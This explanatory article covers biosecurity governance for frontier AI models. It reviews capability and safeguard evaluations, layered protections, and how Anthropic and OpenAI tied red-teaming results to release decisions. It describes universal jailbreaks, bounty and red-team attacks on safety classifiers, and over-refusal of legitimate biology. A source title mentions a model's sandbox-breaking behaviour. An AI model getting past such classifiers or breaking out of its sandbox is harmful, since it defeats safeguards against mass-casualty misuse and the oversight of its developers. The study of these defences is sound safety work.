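# Biosecurity governance for frontier AI: how red-teaming results should inform release decisions and safeguards

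## How tests for biological misuse work and what they are meant to decide

Biosecurity is the work of keeping people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents, such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. It now also covers frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. These models can summarise scientific papers, plan experiments and help work out why an experiment failed. Biologists want this help, but someone trying to build a biological weapon would want it too. Developers and outside testers therefore check, usually before release, how much a model could contribute to such an attempt and whether its safeguards would hinder it. Much of this checking is red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail as a hostile user would. The findings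 should inform whether the developer releases the model, in what form and to whom.

### Why developers single out biology

Every safety framework that frontier AI developers had released by September 2025 referred to biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). These frameworks are developers' own rules for which model abilities call for which precautions. Anthropic's main reason for concern is that a virus can spread far beyond the people first attacked, while most other weapons do their damage locally. Its other reason is that materials are less of a barrier than they once were, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits and equipment are easy to buy. Anthropic still considers this a low-probability, high-impact risk.

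OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because the worst biological outcomes are more severe than the worst chemical outcomes.

Knowledge of biological weapons mostly overlaps with knowledge of medicine, so a developer can't simply leave it out of a model. In The Irish Times' September 2026 article *Artificial intelligence*, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, says the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. Over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, is therefore a real drawback of any protection, since the people turned away may be working on the same diseases that the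 protection is meant to guard against.

Deciding which biology questions an AI model should answer is partly a matter of judgement. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, has made that judgement in a set of 542 test prompts written by PhD-level specialists. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three tiers: ordinary biology that should be open to everyone, risky research topics that should be open to verified researchers, and a narrow band of the most dangerous topics that models should restrict. A model can fail the test by refusing legitimate questions as well as by answering dangerous ones.

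Information is also only part of what an attacker needs. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) stress that the risk depends on the user's intent, training, and access to a laboratory and materials. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and struggle to write it down. In their reading, AI has so far helped more with computer tasks than with bench work. The barriers also differ between attackers. Someone working alone may get good advice and still fail at the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment, and an insider at a laboratory may already have both.

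Developers worry about misuse by both novices and experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the industry body of the large AI developers, distinguishes lowering barriers for non-experts from increasing the harm experts could cause. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for each. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected tools without a human. The expert risk is further from what researchers have demonstrated. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank, reports that AI models have designed new viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published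 study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

### What the model could do, and whether its safeguards hold

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when its safeguards are off or do not interfere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods. Automated assessments ask the model large sets of questions. They are inexpensive to repeat but capture little of the back-and-forth of real use. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model themselves and judge its answers. Human uplift trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have. The British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) gives internet search as an example of such tools.

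Tests for biological misuse differ in how directly they measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities, but this doesn't establish that anyone could carry out the work. Uplift trials provide more direct evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a design in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, so that testers can compare their success rates. Such trials have given mixed results, with weaker effects in laboratory work than on written tasks.

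Steph Guerra, who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the Financial Times, in a report reprinted by The Irish Times, that a complete test would require somebody to make a real weapon. Every capability evaluation is therefore a substitute for an experiment that nobody should run, and somebody has to decide how much its results prove.

Developers make that decision easier by setting capability thresholds beforehand. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "High", is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Developers then use the tests to establish whether the model has reached that level or might have.

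A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections around a model withstand attempts to defeat them. The usual attempt is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks work on only a question or two, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field. Universal jailbreaks concern testers much more because an attacker has many questions to ask. Testers commonly report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test tasks on which an attack obtains a dangerous answer, or the hours skilled people needed to find an attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution.

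A good result on one kind of test is not evidence about the other. In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a model a hundred hard laboratory questions with its safeguards off, and it answers 80 correctly. With the safeguards on, it refuses all hundred. The refusals don't measure the model's ability, because a model that could answer only five of the questions might also have refused them all. If somebody later finds a universal jailbreak, the model may stop refusing, but its ability to answer 80 of the questions will not have changed.

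The weaker model can answer only five questions. That low score is good news, but it gives no reason to think that the model's safeguards would withstand a few hours of determined attempts to bypass them. This may not matter much for the weaker model, but it will matter if the developer uses the same safeguards for a successor that can answer 80.

Testers keep the questions separate by changing the safeguards while keeping the model the same. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied one variant of the model with the biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and others with the full protections customers would have. Without such access, an outside tester can easily mistake a model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge.

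Safeguard test results also go out of date sooner than capability test results, because people keep inventing jailbreaks. A model's underlying ability stays much the same until someone trains it further or connects it to better tools. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore asks developers to state, before gathering evidence, what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, and to plan regular reassessment after release. System cards, the reports developers publish with a model on its tests and safeguards, describe performance at launch, but SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

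### The layers of protection

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The usual layers run from the model's training outwards to the person at the keyboard.

A developer can first filter the training data, removing documents on weapons development and similar material before training begins. A model that was not trained on such material is less able to reproduce it, and this protection stays with every copy of the model. But the Frontier Model Forum lists some limits that are hard to overcome. A model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in conversation or through further training. Filtering more aggressively would remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Chan and colleagues also judge filtering insufficient by itself for specialised biological models.

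Next, developers train the finished model to refuse. They show it examples of requests it should decline and reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. This works for direct requests for help with a weapon, which are probably the most common kind. But it leaves the underlying ability in place, which is why jailbreaks are possible and why further training can undo the refusals. Developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but the model may then become so cautious that it refuses ordinary medical questions.

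A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. This separation is useful because a jailbreak that gets past the model's trained refusals must still get the answer past the classifier. Some classifiers can cut an answer off while the model is producing it. The developer can also set how strict the classifier is, but a stricter setting blocks more legitimate science along with more dangerous answers. Classifiers add some delay and computing expense, and they may miss a harmful purpose that emerges only over a long series of exchanges.

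In account monitoring, automated systems and human reviewers look at how a user behaves over time, and the developer can warn the user, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Action often comes late, and a ban can't take back an answer the user already has or stop them from switching to another company's model. Reviewers also have to tell a dangerous pattern from a virologist's normal work, which is hard to do without intruding on privacy. AI agents carry out long tasks using other software, so the warning signs may be in the code they run and the tools they call, and monitoring designed for chat will miss some of them.

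The last layer is vetting, which means checking who users are before giving them certain abilities. It often takes the form of trusted access, where only vetted people or organisations can use a less restricted version of a model. Of the five layers, vetting comes closest to addressing intent, though only indirectly, since people who have given a real name and an employer have more to lose. It can also reduce some of the over-refusal that the other layers cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that stolen identities can defeat vetting and that it may shut out legitimate users who have reason to stay anonymous. Vetting also does little to stop malicious insiders, whose credentials are genuine.

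The case for stacking these imperfect layers depends on them failing independently. If two layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their failures are independent, but one in ten still does when they miss the same requests, so the second layer adds nothing. A model's refusals and a classifier could well miss the same requests if a developer trained them on similar examples, so testers need to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

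The number of layers available depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can use all five. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so users can run it without the classifier or any monitoring. Filtering and trained refusal come with the download, but the new owner can train the model further, which may weaken them. The remaining protection is outside the model, such as the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA make on orders and customers.

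### From a result to a decision

The members of the Frontier Model Forum typically work in two stages. They first ask whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for that particular release. The possible outcomes are roughly these:

- The developer releases the model with its ordinary protections, because it falls clearly short of the threshold.
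- It releases the model with added safeguards, for example a new classifier or a repair to a weakness that testers found.
- It restricts the release. It may admit a small group of customers first and widen access in stages, or keep some biological abilities for vetted researchers while the public gets a more limited version.
- It delays. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding models back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. For a model at the "Critical" level, OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further and calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.
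- It withdraws a model that is already out, by its own choice or because a government orders it to. This works for a model on the developer's own computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have copied it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of the company's approach. Some developers and outside researchers want the reasoning set out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example.

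The harder disagreement is over what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is. Under the precautionary principle, a developer should add safeguards once it can no longer rule out that its model would give serious help with a biological weapon. It should not wait for proof, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would provide it and a mistake could kill a great many people. Anthropic gives this reasoning for its strongest protections.

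The rival principle is to act only on demonstrated marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and sources already pose. If a search engine or a competitor's model would give the same help, a restriction burdens honest scientists and prevents very little misuse. OpenAI applies part of this principle in its thresholds, which count only help beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide.

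Comparing a model against a 2021 baseline counts everything that AI has added since then. If the baseline were last month's best rival model, almost any single release would look harmless, even if a long run of such releases added up to a large change.

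## Claude Opus 4: safeguards applied because a danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out, based on its tests, that Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it did not claim that the model could do so. The company has published enough about the decision to show how the rule behind it worked and how the company later changed that rule.

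### The threshold and the tests

The rule came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023 that tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools people had in 2023.

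"Significantly" is vague, so Anthropic used two kinds of test to define it more precisely. Any dangerous model should do well on a rule-out test, so a poor score is reassuring. A rule-in test is harder and usually involves human participants, and a good score should show that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests. A good score on one doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes a reason to think the model is safe.

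The most direct test was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm with biosecurity specialists, graded the plans. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4 system card that the control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time. The two virology tasks measured whether an AI agent could by itself work through the steps of acquiring a virus.

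| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 1.70 times the control score | 2.53 times | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times |
| Virology task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Rules out below 0.50; rules in above 0.80 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.635 | 0.72 | The same |

Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 limit in the trial, but Anthropic still declined to clear the model. The margin was thin, because the control group's score of 25% puts the limit at 70%, well within the uncertainty around the 63% scored by the group using Opus 4. On the other hand, all the participants made critical errors, and a written plan is a weak substitute for laboratory work.

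Sonnet 4 wasn't below the rule-out line on either virology task, but Anthropic kept it under ASL-2 because of the rest of the evidence. Deloitte's specialists found it similar to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its uplift was only slightly above the older model's 1.53. "Cannot rule out" was therefore a judgement about the whole set of tests, and someone else could have judged differently.

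The specialists were more worried about Opus 4. After three days of testing, Deloitte's staff reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of the outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

### Why doubt was enough

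Anthropic placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that have crossed the threshold and models that the company hasn't ruled out as having crossed it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained why in an interview for Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but it was close enough that the company wanted to err towards caution.

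Anthropic could also apply the safeguards without delaying the release indefinitely, because they were ready by May 2025. It had anticipated that tests take longer to interpret as a model nears a threshold, so after releasing Sonnet 3.7 it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them. A company with nothing ready could have faced a long delay under the same "cannot rule out" rule. Anthropic also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it.

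*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an outside analysis of eight developers by the research organisation Epoch AI, questions the tests but mostly supports the decision. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for the uplift trial, and five times a control score of 25% would be 125%, so it is unclear what the upper limit meant. Epoch AI did not find strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests made the danger plausible and no available test could rule it out, so Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was largely justified.

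This kind of caution depends on the developer testing for dangers. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human trial on biological weapons, although Epoch AI mentions an earlier text-based trial for Meta's Llama 3. A company that runs fewer tests will have fewer worrying results to explain, so a rule that depends on the company's own doubts will constrain it less.

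### What the ASL-3 safeguards do

The security half of ASL-3 aims to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's parameters, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the other protections. Perrigo reports that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by nation states.

The other half concerns misuse by customers. The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which Anthropic acknowledged could reasonably be read in more than one way. It chose to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected a reading that would have required it to block every route, or to block the likely ones perfectly.

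Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This is why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Its safeguards are meant to make these jailbreaks hard to find and to shorten the time for which any of them works:

- Constitutional Classifiers work in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. The name comes from the "constitution", a written list of prohibited, borderline and permitted uses from which Anthropic generates training examples.
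- Slower and more powerful classifiers go through conversations afterwards, looking for anything the first ones missed.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and hired firms watch public forums and black markets for others.
- When a jailbreak turns up, Anthropic can retrain the classifiers on variations of it.
- Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants after checking the organisation and its security.

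In one test, retraining the classifier cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building and checking the new classifier took a few hours, though deploying it could add days. Retraining also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic did not expect these measures to prevent every jailbreak. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It thought this was acceptable because an attacker would need help for much longer than a day at a time, and because most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. This argument is weaker against someone who gets a good plan in a single session and then carries it out alone. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not confident about how likely this was, and it left such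 threats out of its main analysis.

### Thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-known evidence for the classifiers, a two-month trial in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in the trial. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

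Anthropic then built a lighter version. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% succeeded with the new classifiers. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, whereas the 0.38-point figure is for the lighter version, which was evaluated with automated tests.

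In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. By the end of the week, after 339 serious participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, four had obtained answers to all eight questions, taking 50 hours on average. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. In some ways, the four had an easier task than a real attacker would, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the contest.

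Opus 4 launched with different classifiers from those in the trials. They were smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate requests by mistake, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the trials suggested. In its automated tests, however, the system it was about to release blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

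Later attacks on the older design were more successful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. These took 27 hours on average to find. The researchers, all at Anthropic, replaced the old design with one that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. To save computing, a first check looks at every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check needs little extra computing because it reads signals the main model already produces while writing its answer.

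The finished system flagged 0.05% of real customers' exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. It used about 27 times less computing than the earlier version and 40 times less than the team's first attempt at the new design, which had used about 50% more than the earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

An average flag rate of 0.05% can still mean that the classifiers often stop a few people's exchanges. If biology research made up 1% of all exchanges and accounted for every flag, the classifiers would stop one biology exchange in twenty.

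### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

A failed red-teaming attempt shows that a particular group, given a certain amount of time and a certain reward, did not break one version of a system on one set of questions. If skilled people fail after hundreds of hours, a novice is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon. The effort needed to break a safeguard is also a reasonable way to compare it with others.

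A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bug bounty finds none. The best evidence for this is in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the new system, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not describe a similar success against the finished system, but if only the bounty had tested the intermediate version, "none found" would have been true of that version too.

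The first trial also defined universal jailbreaks narrowly, so one that got answers to nine out of ten questions would not have counted, though it might be quite useful to an attacker. However, many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The size of the gap between the two jailbreaks worried them, because it suggests that attackers could develop jailbreaks that do less damage.

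Classifiers also protect only the conversations they screen. Anthropic left them off for a large volume of contractors' work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Red-teaming would not have detected this.

### The 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

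Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), does not mention the pledge, but it explains why the company thought the old structure was failing. One problem was what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and slower laboratory studies have been ambiguous and tend to finish after more powerful models have come out. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened that argument. It also found the political climate hostile to regulation and thought that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future levels alone.

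The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a risk report every three to six months and a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

It is unclear whether the old rule would have survived in any case. Anthropic says it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. The company gave up the pledge before reaching a level at which keeping it might have meant stopping, which is when a commitment to pause matters most.

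### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now judges chemical and biological risk against two thresholds. CB-1 concerns known weapons and, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the policy, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and users with much more expertise.

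The CB-1 threshold is no longer much disputed. The notes record that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, had probably crossed it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that in June the company released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, for a restricted set of users. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic found the model had met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet applied protective measures for both.

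Anthropic has treated later models similarly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes a single model with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic again concluded that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as having CB-1 capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

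Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It says Fable's "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" allow it to offer the model to everyone (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Refusals have become less frequent. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), and early testing of Fable 5.2 showed a further drop of about 40% from Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

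CB-2 is more contentious because Anthropic has changed its wording. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the two versions. The old one covered assistance to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new one, a model must be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification and listed the updated threshold in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). But The Next Web notes that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers without meeting the new threshold. The old threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" such people, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could have ruled that out.

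### The developer as its own judge

Anthropic writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides what they mean and can then change the threshold. As Perrigo pointed out when Opus 4 came out, no regulator checks whether the company is following its policy, and breaking it carries no penalty beyond a damaged reputation. Epoch AI adds that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and delay. It suggests putting more trust in outside evaluators.

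Some critics think Anthropic was already weakening its commitments in 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company changed an earlier commitment around the release of Opus 4. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken a commitment, since it was only treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worries that the new CB-2 wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He takes the thresholds seriously but no longer literally, and expects developers to change them when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless.

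gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring these abilities creates a bias towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human labour. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, several months before the model's release. If good tests are slow and a threshold requires proof that a model can almost fully replace experts, a model could be very helpful to an attacker for some time before anyone declares the threshold crossed.

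Anthropic defends itself partly by citing its record. It says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it applied the safeguards even when the evidence was ambiguous. The Opus 4 decision supports this, since Anthropic could have used an uplift score below its own limit to justify not applying them. It showed similar caution when it applied CB-2 protections to Mythos 5 while denying that the model had reached CB-2. Because it applied those protections anyway, the rewording has probably affected users less than it has affected what Anthropic is obliged to do later.

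The reply also appeals to openness. Anthropic says it would rather admit that the old commitments were unrealistic than define the higher levels so loosely that compliance became easy. It shares its full biological results with outside testing partners. Help Net Security reports that three external organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Sharing results and allowing outside tests make bad judgements easier to catch, but the outsiders cannot overrule them. Under the February policy, independent experts must publicly review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. When Anthropic announced this requirement, it said its current models did not yet need such a review and that it was running pilots.

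## OpenAI's biology safeguards: from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, even though it had no proof that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic had made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Outside testers found ways past early versions of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before launch. In November 2026, OpenAI also fixed a weakness that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra. In both cases, OpenAI itself decided whether the fixes were good enough.

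### What "High" and "Critical" require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it can help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expects such a model to make familiar kinds of biological terrorism more likely and more frequent. A model is Critical if it can help experts create new threats, or if it can create a threat entirely by itself. A Critical model could help create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, which might kill millions of people.

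OpenAI's duties also start at different times for High and Critical models. A High model needs security controls during development and strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

A Critical rating doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release, though. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but began releasing it in September 2026, planning to give only a group of testers the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. OpenAI could presumably release a model rated Critical in biology with similar restrictions if it thought its safeguards were good enough.

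### The July 2025 precaution

In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology, and Fortune (2025) reported a warning from OpenAI executives that such models could help people with no scientific background. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold.

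The tests had given mixed results. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than OpenAI's earlier models, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the earlier models but fell short of the median expert's 42%. Its advantage was clearer on questions that required searching many sources. SecureBio chose ten very specialised questions of this kind that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

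Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that had no trained refusals. They thought it could turn days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. But it made errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

OpenAI argued for caution because its previous models were already close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor by itself, but enough of them would eventually push a model over the threshold.

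### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, so it focused on preventing universal jailbreaks and banning users who kept asking for dangerous material. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also treats this long period of use as the reason detection is feasible. OpenAI also planned for experts working with known threats, although its High threshold covers only novices.

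ChatGPT agent's first layer of protection was its training. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs, it responded safely 87.9% of the time. The second layer was a pair of classifiers. A fast one passed conversations about biology to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it was meant to catch. About a third of what it flagged was acceptable, but OpenAI tolerated these false positives in order to miss less.

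These percentages come from different test sets, so combining them gives only a rough estimate for the whole system. The trained model failed on about 12% of its hard prompts, and the reasoning model missed about 16% of its hard examples. If the failures were independent, about 2% of very hard requests would get past both. If the reasoning model missed every request that the trained model mishandled, about 12% would.

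OpenAI also tested the safeguards on novices. People with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about known biological agents, one using search engines and other ordinary resources and the other using those resources plus ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and did not find one, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect. Participants used the model with its safeguards on, so the trial provides little evidence about what they could have done after a successful jailbreak.

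### What testers found before the 2025 launch

Sixteen red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs sent OpenAI 179 submissions. They considered 110 of these unsafe, and 25 others were examples of over-refusal. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed the problem or decided, after a manual review, that its policy allowed the content.

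FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. FAR.AI thought ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested. But it warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the rest of the system.

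The UK's AI Security Institute had more success, finding seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. It found them over four rounds of attack and repair, beginning with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI gave it an advantage over ordinary attackers by letting it see the monitoring system's reasoning and the policy text. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and said it would give the institute the updated system for further testing, which had not yet happened when the system card appeared.

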